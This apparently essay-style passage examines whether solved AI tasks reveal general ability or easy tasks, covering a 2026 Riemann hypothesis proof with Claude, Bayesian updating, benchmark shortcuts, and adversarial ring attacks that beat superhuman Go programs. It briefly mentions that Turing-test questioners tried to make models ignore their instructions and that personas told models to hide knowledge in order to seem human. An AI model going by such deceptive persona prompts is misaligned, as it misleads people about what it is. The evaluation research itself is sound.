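# What a Solved Task Shows About the Task and What It Shows About the AI System

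## Two conclusions that can follow from one solved task

People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) want to know what abilities a system has, but they can observe only its performance. They therefore give the system a task that seems to require a certain ability. If the system succeeds, it may well have that ability. But the task may also require less than the evaluators supposed, in which case they have learned something about the task and little about the system. This doubt matters most for tasks that people had thought only a general intelligence could solve.

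The Riemann hypothesis is a recent case. It is a conjecture about how accurately one can estimate the number of primes up to a given size, and mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 150 years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument, instead of a conventional paper. A day later, independent mathematicians confirmed with several proof-checkers that every step was valid.

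In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI. According to Yudkowsky, people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the one whose solution would signal dangerously capable AI. After earlier results, one could still ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Yudkowsky thought this proof settled that question, and he expected the methods to generalize to anything with a definite test, which would include the work of improving AI.

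In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the proof amazing but denied that it showed general intelligence. Alpöge had guided the work for months. He and Claude had also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that a large community spent years building. Mathlib is presumably of little use in biology, business or robotics. The proof reminded Marcus of Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997, a feat of brute force that did not carry over to much else.

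Yudkowsky and Marcus disagree less than they seem to. Both link the success to the fact that a computer can check a proof. Marcus thinks such checking is rarely possible outside mathematics, while Yudkowsky thinks it is possible in many other areas, including AI research. Alpöge's account partly supports each of them. He says he chose the ideas to combine and steered towards the right setting, and then Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof cannot settle the question, because it is equally correct whether the method behind it is narrow or general.

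### Tasks, systems and abilities

A task is a problem or set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. The Riemann hypothesis is a task with one item and a very strict scoring rule. A benchmark is a task with many items and a published score that lets people compare systems. The system is whatever produces the answers, meaning the model and its harness (the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions and allows a number of attempts). Part of Marcus's objection concerns what people count as part of the system. If Alpöge is included, the success belongs to Alpöge and Claude together, and we learn less from it about Claude.

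A general capability carries over to tasks that differ in content, format and difficulty from those on which the system first showed it. The direct sign of one is transfer, or success on a new kind of task without further training for it. People outside the field care about general capabilities. Kearns (2026) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file taxes or teach children. But researchers mostly report benchmark results as though the score and the ability were the same thing.

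Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024, and found that only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems meant to probe mathematical reasoning. An answer is marked correct if it matches the stored answer exactly. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, though they suspect that scores rose partly because some models had met the questions in training. They are more cautious about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

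Words like "reasoning" make the wider reading more likely. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) points out that people understand the word as they would if it described another person, and infer all the abilities that usually come with it.

How far a score reaches depends on what else one is prepared to assume. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as a formula:

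M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of added assumptions, and I is the inference, which follows only from M(F) and A together. One modest inference is that the average error on a test is a good estimate of the average error on further items from the same source. It rests on the familiar assumptions that the test items are independent of the models (so nobody has trained on them), that they are independent draws from one fixed source, and that there are enough of them. Current methods correctly label about 99.87% of the handwritten digits in a benchmark called MNIST, and under these assumptions one can expect them to do about as well on new digits of the same kind. Testing them on more MNIST digits, however many, would not show whether they can read the handwriting on a doctor's prescription, because that is a different kind of data.

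Contamination breaks the assumption of independence. A test is contaminated when its items, their answers or close copies appear in a system's training data or in sources the system can look up, which allows the system to score by recall. Evaluators guard against this with a held-out test, whose items they keep from the system and its developers until they run the test. Even when every item is new to the system, though, it can still get them right for the wrong reason.

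### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks, where the test items resemble the training data, but fails on items that differ systematically from that data.

*Artificial Intelligence Takes Shortcuts Too* (2025) gives an example with camels and horses. If every camel in the training pictures stands on sand and every horse on grass, a classifier can label them all correctly from the background alone. It will also label new, held-out pictures correctly, as long as they follow the same pattern. The article reports a test of a leading image-description site, which correctly identified a camel in a desert and a horse in a field. Given two pictures that each showed one camel and one horse, the site described the pair in the desert as two camels and the pair on greener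 ground as two horses. The article also cites a 2022 study in which image models were right more than 80% of the time on ordinary pictures but 35% of the time when the object had a different background. Those figures are for 2022 models, but the site evidently still made the same kind of error when it was tested.

Geirhos and colleagues built a smaller demonstration, in which a simple neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. At least three rules would have worked on the training pictures: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and position (the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners). Each rule would also get a perfect score on new pictures with the same layout, so a test on those pictures cannot show which rule the network learned. When the researchers changed the positions, the network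 did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had learned position. People tell such pictures apart by shape, and they tend to assume that anything else that succeeds also uses shape.

The 2020 definition depends on knowing what is in the training data. For a language model trained on much of the internet, nobody can say precisely which test items resemble that data. A more useful definition refers to the ability the test is meant to measure. A shortcut is then a way of solving the test items that fails on other items that require that ability. The background rule is a shortcut under either definition. So is a trick for guessing the right answer in a multiple-choice exam from the options' lengths, even if the model learned it from text that looks nothing like the exam.

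Geirhos and colleagues also adapt Lloyd Morgan's canon, a maxim from animal psychology. They advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would adequately explain what it did. They give the example of rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which rats see poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the skill once the experimenters controlled for smell. However, the maxim is only advice about where to start, and it does not make a shortcut any more probable in a particular case. A critic who relies on it should describe a shortcut that could have produced the result.

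### How one success changes two beliefs

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates why a solved task supports both conclusions at once. Let G be the statement that the system has the general ability, and N the statement that the task needs it. Before the test, an observer gives G a probability of 10% and N a probability of 80%, and treats the two as independent. A system with the ability always solves the task. A system without it never solves the task if N is true, and solves it half the time if N is false.

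Write g and n for the starting probabilities of G and N, and s for the chance, one half, that a system without the ability solves a task that does not need it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

P(G | solved) = g / [g + (1 − g)(1 − n)s] = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.09) ≈ 53%

P(N | solved) = gn / [g + (1 − g)(1 − n)s] = 0.08 / (0.10 + 0.09) ≈ 42%

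The observer now thinks it more likely than not that the system is general, and also more likely than not that the task did not require it to be. These conclusions are consistent. The observer's earlier beliefs implied only a 0.19 chance of success, which is the denominator, so the success is evidence against both of those beliefs.

People often make only half of this revision. When a language model does something impressive, they conclude that it is surprisingly general but forget to conclude that the behaviour took less general intelligence than they had thought. The 2023 essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* calls this second conclusion the "missing update". The essay also suggests why people's initial estimate of the intelligence required tends to be too high. Somebody who talks sensibly about an abstract branch of mathematics can nearly always recognize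 its structures in a new setting, so among humans the talk is good evidence of understanding. But developers optimize language models for tasks that are short, easy to score and rich in examples, so a model may talk sensibly without that understanding. Models have improved enormously since 2023, but the warning against applying human expectations to them does not depend on how good they are.

People can just as easily forget the other half and decide after every success that the task was never a real test. With these numbers, that would mean leaving G at 10% even though the evidence has raised it above 50%.

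The observer then gives the system a second test. Systems with the ability pass it 90% of the time, and systems without the ability pass it 10% of the time. The table covers both tests for all four combinations of G and N.

| | Before any test | After solving the task | Then passes the second test | Then fails the second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the ability; task needs it | 8% | 42% | 73% | 9% |
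| Has the ability; task does not need it | 2% | 11% | 18% | 2% |
| Lacks the ability; task needs it | 72% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lacks the ability; task does not need it | 18% | 47% | 9% | 89% |

Passing the second test raises G to 91% and brings N back up to 73%. Failing it lowers G to 11%, about where it began, and N to 9%. After the solved task, the odds on G are 10 to 9. A pass multiplies them by 9, the ratio of 90% to 10%, giving 10 to 1, and a failure divides them by 9, giving 10 to 81. N changes too, even if the second test is unrelated to the original task, because a system without the ability can only have solved that task if the task did not need it.

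The solved task by itself therefore leaves the two explanations almost level, and the follow-up test decides which conclusion wins.

Observers who apply the rule correctly can still disagree for a while if they start with different beliefs in N. With everything else unchanged, an observer who was 95% sure that the task needed the ability is 82% sure of G after the success, while one who was 50% sure is only 31% sure of G. A pass on the second test raises these figures to 98% and 80%, so the observers are much closer to agreement.

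Much of the argument over the Riemann hypothesis seems to be about that starting belief. Yudkowsky sets it high because people had singled out the problem for decades. Marcus has a reason to set it low, which is that mathematics gives an AI system a mechanical checker and an enormous library. Mowshowitz reports that just before Alpöge announced a proof, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected one in about 2035. This shows how improbable a success had seemed, but not which belief was wrong.

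### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation's largest omission is that generality comes in degrees. It treats a system as either having the general ability or lacking it, but Claude's ability might extend only to number theory with an expert guiding it, to mathematics in general, or to any problem whose solution can be checked mechanically. Each possibility needs a different follow-up test. Success on a hard problem in another checkable field, such as proving that a piece of software has no errors, would count against the narrowest possibility. It would reveal little about Claude's ability to negotiate a contract, which is one of the examples Marcus borrows of abilities the proof doesn't demonstrate.

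The calculation also combines every way of succeeding without the ability into a single number, s. Real tasks may allow several shortcuts, and a second test can block one but not another. Suppose a shortcut from the first task still works on the second often enough that systems without the ability pass it 50% of the time. A pass then raises G only to 67% and N only to 53%. Evaluators rarely know this pass rate, and they can estimate it only for shortcuts someone has thought of. *Artificial Intelligence Takes Shortcuts Too* makes the same point about training, where pictures of animals on random backgrounds will stop a model from relying on the background but not from relying on the lighting.

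The calculation also assumes that the second test measures the ability in question. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes a case close to the failure column of the table, in which language models had done well on established benchmarks but had difficulty with tasks in specially constructed languages. The paper explains this by lowering N, arguing that many benchmarks do not clearly establish that success on them requires the ability they are supposed to measure. It considers whether the new tasks probe some other ability, but rejects this because abstraction sensitive to meaning is a necessary part of much that people call reasoning. That premise is reasonable, but it concerns what "reasoning" covers, and a defender of the older benchmarks could reject it while accepting all the scores.

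Finally, the observer in the calculation chose the task before seeing the result, which is not how news about AI usually works. Suppose there are ten tasks like the original one, each with an independent 80% chance of needing the ability, and an observer hears only that the system has solved at least one. A system without the ability has a 10% chance of solving each task, and so a 65% chance of solving at least one. Hearing this raises G from 10% to only about 15%, compared with 53% after success on a task picked in advance. This is why it matters to Yudkowsky's argument that people named the Riemann hypothesis beforehand, rather than choosing it after it was solved.

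## Past milestones and what was learned from them

A milestone is a task that people expected, before any machine had solved it, to reveal something about machine intelligence. Chess, Go, the Turing test and a set of pronoun puzzles called Winograd schemas were all milestones, and AI systems have since succeeded at all four. For each one, we can check what people expected success to show, how the system succeeded, what it still could not do, and what became of its method. The method is easy to overlook, but a narrow system may come from a method that works almost anywhere. A critic who rightly dismisses the system as a trick can therefore still be wrong about the method.

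### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellectual activity. People who play chess well can plan, judge unfamiliar positions and learn from their mistakes, and it was hard to see how a program could play well without these abilities.

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match without most of the abilities that chess had been thought to require. It worked mainly by search. From the current position it generated the possible moves, the possible replies, the replies to those, and so on. It scored the positions at the ends of these sequences with a formula its engineers had built for chess, and chose the move that led to the best score if both sides played well. It examined about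 200 million positions a second. Computers in 1958 were far too slow for this, so a good chess program then would have needed a more selective kind of judgement. Whether a task needs an ability depends partly on how much computing power is available as a substitute.

Deep Blue's win surprised many specialists. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) recalled telling his students a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He also pointed out that Deep Blue could not recognize a chess piece, pick one up, or talk about the game it had just won.

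Search was a standard AI technique before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and remained one afterwards, but Deep Blue's chess knowledge and special hardware had little use elsewhere. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) counts chess among the problems that researchers solved without much effect on AI as a whole.

### Go

Go looked harder than chess for computers to master. Players take turns placing stones on a board and capture enemy groups by surrounding them. Each turn offers far more moves than in chess, and nobody had written a good formula for judging a position, so many people thought strong play depended on intuition.

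In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes the 37th move of the second game, which nearly all commentators said no human would play. DeepMind's engineers found that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a calculator of probabilities, but this move convinced him that it was creative. One of the engineers called AlphaGo "obviously just some computer program", and Dean, who teaches a university course on the techniques behind it, basically agrees.

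AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest promising moves and estimate who was winning, and it searched mainly the lines of play that looked best. DeepMind trained the networks on human games and then on games that AlphaGo played against itself. The program could only play Go, but DeepMind's later programs AlphaZero and MuZero used versions of its method to master chess and other games. Kocijan and colleagues say that AlphaGo's combination of self-play and learning by trial and error greatly influenced AI research and made later progress possible in Diplomacy, a board game that involves negotiation.

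Six years after the match, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that programs of this kind had a serious gap in their understanding of Go. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. During training, the attacker could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. It first learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too early. After the researchers blocked that trick and repeated the training, the new attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, which the attacker then captured. This attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of the best human players. KataGo usually estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often its estimate fell only one move before it lost the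 ring.

The attacker was such a poor Go player that even novices could beat it, yet it beat the world's strongest Go program, a task that seems to require great skill.

People can use the same strategy. One member of the research team, a Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program without computer help. The expert even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five other strong programs that lose to the same kind of attack.

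KataGo's skill is real, since it beats professionals who play normally. But it judges whether a group of stones is safe by using a shortcut, which works in nearly every position that arises between strong players but fails in positions that a beginner can learn to handle. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, apparently without anyone exploiting this weakness.

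Attempts to repair it have had limited success. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting some of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker then almost stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of its games against the repaired program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others:

- A KataGo network from May 2024, which had received much more of the same training, lost 56% of its games to a new attacker, even when it searched 65,536 positions before each move.
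- The researchers trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. A fresh attacker then won 81% of its games against the final defender, with less than 5% of the computing power that the defender's training had used.
- They built a Go program on a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat that one as well.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that look much alike to a human player. The researchers suspect self-play causes this weakness, because a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore such positions.

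The weakness probably still exists. In August 2026 Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said that people could beat the best programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them a nine-stone handicap, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). This is one player's account, not an experiment, but it fits the earlier results.

A month before, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, had beaten KataGo by two games to one, according to the Korean newspaper report *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). Shin apparently won by careful conventional play, so the match is little evidence about the ring attack. He also had a two-stone advantage and five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move, according to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). *There are (probably) no superhuman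 Go AIs* cites the ring attack to argue that the label "superhuman" is wrong, because strong human players can beat the strongest programs. KataGo is superhuman in its usual results against people, but not if the word means that no person can beat it.

### The Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed Winograd schemas in 2010 as a better test of understanding than the Turing test. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ by one or two words, which change what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. People resolve the pronoun without noticing, and they seem to use their knowledge of how objects fit into containers.

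Levesque tried to prevent systems from finding the answer without common sense. The test excludes a sentence about women and pills in which "they" are pregnant, because pills cannot be pregnant. It also excludes a sentence about a racing car and a school bus in which "it" is going fast, because "fast" often appears near "racing car". The testers use one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so any clue that ignores the word changed between the two sentences will be right only half the time. The test's creators expected that a system would need common sense to do well, and that a system with that much common sense would be able to acquire more.

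Nine years later, in 2019, a system did well. The best of six entrants in a 2016 competition had scored 58% on a set of similar pronoun problems, where guessing would give about 50%. In May 2019 a system reached 72.5% on 273 sentences from the original collection, and in November another reached 90.1%. Both were language models that their developers had trained on very large amounts of text and then tuned on pronoun puzzles. The puzzles used for the later system included a large new collection called WinoGrande.

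Kocijan and colleagues, including two creators of the original test and Gary Marcus, concluded that the test had failed because, although it was easy for people and easy to score, it did not adequately test common sense. Word association was enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences, despite Levesque's rules. When other researchers removed such clues and changed the training and scoring, the models' results fell significantly. Models that chose the right answer often could not explain it correctly, or even pick the right explanation from a list. The schemas also covered only a small part of common sense, with almost nothing on ethics or on what people know about one another's beliefs.

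Some people had predicted this. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned in an email that the challenge would lead to ingenious brute-force techniques for solving the puzzles without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

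The method's later history was quite different from Deep Blue's. Kocijan and colleagues suggested replacing the schemas with broader tasks, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Language models now do both routinely, and their developers still begin by training them on large amounts of text.

### The Turing test

*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) compares the failure of Winograd schemas to that of the Turing test, because a system could exploit weaknesses in either test without having human-level intelligence. Alan Turing described his test in 1950. A questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, both of which claim to be human, and tries to tell which is which. Turing intended the test to be very broad, so the questioner could raise almost any subject.

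Simple programs had some success at the Turing test from the start. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed and filling in templates. But *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) notes that the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the test, ended in 2020 without awarding its grand prize.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) provided the first solid evidence that an AI system had passed the test. The study recruited 126 students and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 usable games. In each game, a questioner chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. Some of the language models received only background information, such as recent news, and a short instruction to convince the questioner that they were human. Others were also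 told to adopt the persona of a shy young person who used slang and knew a lot about internet culture.

| System | Persona? | Questioner chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

A machine passes the Turing test if questioners cannot reliably pick out the human, which means they choose the machine as the human about half the time or more. In "Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" (2025), GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B both passed when prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, and questioners chose GPT-4.5 more often than the real person. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored low, which shows that the questioners weren't simply guessing.

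These figures are poor evidence of intelligence. GPT-4o and ELIZA scored about the same, though GPT-4o could write programs and explain physics and ELIZA could do neither. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model more intelligent. It included an instruction not to show wide knowledge, which was good advice, because questioners who judged a witness human for not knowing something were unusually likely to be right. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, not intelligence directly.

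"Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" argues that the models could not have passed by superficial tricks alone, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This is a fair point about imitation, but the typical game contained only eight messages, which gives a person little chance to show much intelligence. The questioners who did best said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried to make it ignore its instructions.

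The models that took the Turing test were general-purpose systems that had not been built to pass as human, and they were much more capable than the test could show. GPT-4.5 may well have had abilities that people hoped the test would detect, but passing it didn't require them.

### What disqualifies a solution

After each success, critics said the system had solved the task in the wrong way. Some said Deep Blue did not understand chess because it only searched through moves "blindly". McDermott thought the usual version of this complaint was confused. He agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent, but his reason was that it was so narrow. He thought intelligence was essentially breadth, the ability to respond creatively to many kinds of situation.

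McDermott replied that any real explanation of intelligence has to refer, at some level, to steps that are not intelligent themselves, such as the activity of a single neuron. The calculations of a truly intelligent computer will therefore look just as blind as Deep Blue's. People think otherwise because they are unaware of most of what happens in their own minds. Suppose a grandmaster unconsciously compares each position with 10,000 positions studied in the past. When the right one "just occurs" to the grandmaster, we call it insight, but we would call a computer mechanical if we saw it make the same 10,000 comparisons.

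The best-known argument against judging a machine by performance alone comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In 1981 he imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to say next. It could converse on any subject, but most people would deny that it was thinking, because whoever wrote the replies did all the thinking. If they are right, broad performance isn't enough to show that a machine thinks, and the way it produces its answers matters in itself.

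Nobody could build Block's machine in practice, because the number of possible conversations is far too large. A real machine with the same breadth would have to work out most of its replies. This leaves the philosophical question open, but it means evaluators can mostly treat breadth and mechanism as two sources of evidence about the same thing. For example, anyone who knew how Deep Blue chose its moves could predict without a test that it could not translate French. Evaluators who know that KataGo learned from games against itself have a reason to try positions that rarely occur in such games.

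McDermott is therefore right that "it only searches" is not an objection on its own. It becomes one when the critic names tasks the mechanism will fail on, so that somebody can check. Kocijan and colleagues draw a related lesson from the schemas. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve pronouns because people seem to use it, but a machine may do the task in another way. Finding that it does so does not show how well its method will work on other tasks.

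### Moving goalposts

People tend to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a tendency called the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it as an odd paradox in which successes become part of other disciplines and AI researchers are left with only the unsolved problems. A popular saying defines AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet". Enthusiasts often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by raising the standard each time a machine meets it.

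People may change a standard for intelligence because they have learned that it was a poor one. Chess is a mild example. Kocijan and colleagues write that people did not believe chess and Go were essential to building an intelligent agent, since most humans are bad at both and no less intelligent for it. Newell, Shaw and Simon did believe that chess was essential, or close to it, in 1958. But the argument about ordinary humans is a good one, and it would have been just as good then.

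In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander proposed three explanations for why AI has passed so many milestones without being recognised as intelligent. Perhaps it is unexpectedly easy to imitate intelligence without having it, as ELIZA did. Perhaps human egos are too fragile for people ever to call a machine intelligent. Or perhaps "intelligence" is a meaningless concept, because whatever produces it turns out to be search, statistics or pattern matching. Alexander accepts all three. A single advance usually looks to him like a cheap trick, but when he considers many together, the sceptics seem to be moving the goalposts. When he considers the whole history as soberly as he can, he favours the third.

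The first two explanations predict different results on follow-up tests. A system that only imitates intelligence should fail them. If human vanity is the problem, the system should pass, and people would still deny its intelligence. The third explanation resembles McDermott's argument but goes too far. Physicists explain heat as the motion of molecules, none of which is hot, and nobody concludes that heat is a meaningless concept.

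Some of what critics call moving the goalposts is the "missing update" that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen describes in the 2023 essay, in which people lower their estimate of how much intelligence a task requires. Benson-Tilsen compares this to search engines. Someone who did not know that people had written the pages might marvel that a computer could suddenly produce excellent poetry. The computer's new ability is real and useful, but it is not the ability to write poems.

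A reader of the essay objected that language models often fail to behave like a person who understands a subject, but also fail to behave like one who doesn't. The reader also argued that if one capability after another arrives with fewer new ideas than experts expected, the remaining ones may need fewer too. The reader conceded that the missing update weakens this second argument, but thought it still had some force. Benson-Tilsen answered that he distrusts reasoning that lumps all "capabilities" together. Neither position refutes the other, and the cases support both. Chess needed less than Newell, Shaw and Simon supposed, and the Winograd schemas needed less than their creators supposed. The skill at chess did not extend to other tasks, while the method that solved the schemas kept improving.

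### Which dismissals aged well

Critics who dismissed Deep Blue predicted correctly that its success at chess would not carry over to other kinds of thinking. The reason they gave, however, was often the poor one that McDermott attacked.

The predictions in Hofstadter's email have a more mixed record. He was right that a system could solve the schemas without understanding language, at least if Kocijan and colleagues are correct about the models of 2019. But he also expected the work to be a distraction, because people drawn to such a narrow puzzle would be unlikely to take up the deeper problem of understanding. That was wrong for the method that succeeded. Researchers tuned the models on pronoun puzzles only at the end, and most of the models' ability came from earlier training on text, which was not aimed at pronouns.

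This difference was visible at the time. Nearly everything in Deep Blue was specific to chess. Most of the entrants in the 2016 Winograd competition had given their systems only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and those systems did no better than chance on new ones. AlphaGo was in between, since it applied a general learning method to a single game. Dismissing a result seems safer when most of the system was made for the task it solved. Four cases are too few to establish this as a rule, and it is easy to find a pattern in them with hindsight.

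Famous cases are also a badly selected sample. Chess, Go and the Winograd schemas became milestones partly because success was easy to recognize, but a clear score also lets developers train a system to do the task. Kocijan and colleagues note that tests that are easy to score are often less conclusive for this reason. Writers then choose which milestones to retell. A list meant to show that sceptics change their criteria once a machine meets them will consist of successes that sceptics dismissed. It will leave out undisputed successes and the tasks that machines still cannot do.

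The known weaknesses are a selected sample too. Wang and colleagues found the ring attack only by training an attacker for more than 2,200 days of processor time on specialized chips, and few other milestones have had a comparable search for failures. Counting the famous cases is therefore a poor way to estimate how often a solved task turns out to need no general ability. A fair estimate would need a list of tasks written in advance, including those still unsolved, and equally thorough follow-up tests of every system that succeeded.

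## Finding and removing the questions that shortcuts can answer

Searching a successful system for hidden weaknesses can take a lot of work, as it did with KataGo. Examining the test often takes less. In a partial-input audit, evaluators show a simple program only part of each question, so that it cannot solve the task as intended. If the program still does much better than chance, the questions contain clues that a stronger system could also use.

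### Answering with half the question missing

The best-known audits concern natural language inference, a task in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) quotes one researcher who thought that solving this task perfectly "entails human level understanding of language".

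To build SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs, researchers showed paid online workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier using only the words and two-word phrases in the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of the test questions correctly without the premises, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts, the classifier scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common answer.

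The clues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a caption quickly, they wrote "nobody" or "not", or said that someone was sleeping. To write a sentence that followed from it, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". They probably got this idea from the example in their instructions, which contained both "animals" and "outdoors".

Poliak and colleagues ran a similar audit on ten datasets, and on six their program clearly did better than always guessing the most common answer. On one of the six, it scored 86.6% from the hypotheses alone, while the best published system, which was given both sentences, had scored 80.6%.

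This kind of audit proves that a shortcut exists, but not that a particular system uses it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the SNLI test into questions their classifier had answered correctly and those it had got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap suggests that the system relied on the clues. But a system that used only those clues would have failed nearly all of the second group, so this one must also have been comparing the sentences, and its overall score of 86.5% reflected both.

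Those systems are obsolete, but the problem remains. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in hypotheses written by three language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked better on the other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models may share writing patterns. Multiple-choice tests have a related weakness, since the right option can stand out because the wrong ones are often artificial. The blogger shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, reports that at least half of MMMU Pro, a test of understanding images and text together, can be answered without the images.

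### Letter counts in biology tests

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn that a model can also solve some tests of biological AI using only simple statistics, such as a sequence's length or the proportions of the four DNA letters. They recommend checking that a model's performance does not fall sharply once evaluators control for these features.

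Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, measured how well simple statistics can solve 57 tasks about DNA. One task was to recognize promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. They counted how often each possible run of six letters occurred in a sequence, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 numbers and discards nearly all information about where each run occurred. They then trained the same kind of classifier on these counts and on the internal representation of the sequence in each of five models that had learned from large amounts of DNA, much as language models learn from text.

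| Model | Tasks on which the counts beat the model | Tasks on which adding the model to the counts helped |
|---|---|---|
| NTv3 | 13 of 57 | 46 of 57 |
| Caduceus | 26 of 57 | 35 of 57 |
| HyenaDNA | 40 of 57 | 18 of 57 |
| DNABERT-2 | 44 of 57 | 18 of 57 |
| Evo2-1B | 52 of 57 | 8 of 57 |

A respectable score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned more than letter counts, though NTv3 evidently has. The other models might do better with further training on each task, which the study did not try.

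Short patterns of letters matter in real biology, so counting them is not always a shortcut. A classifier that recognizes a protein's binding site by its typical pattern may be doing what a biologist wants. Counting becomes a shortcut when people take the score as a sign that the model understands how the parts of a genome work together. General-purpose language models may have a similar limit. *GenomeQA* (Long, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading ones on raw DNA sequences. They did better than guessing and could exploit letter proportions and short patterns, but did worse when a task needed several steps of inference.

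### SWAG and HellaSwag

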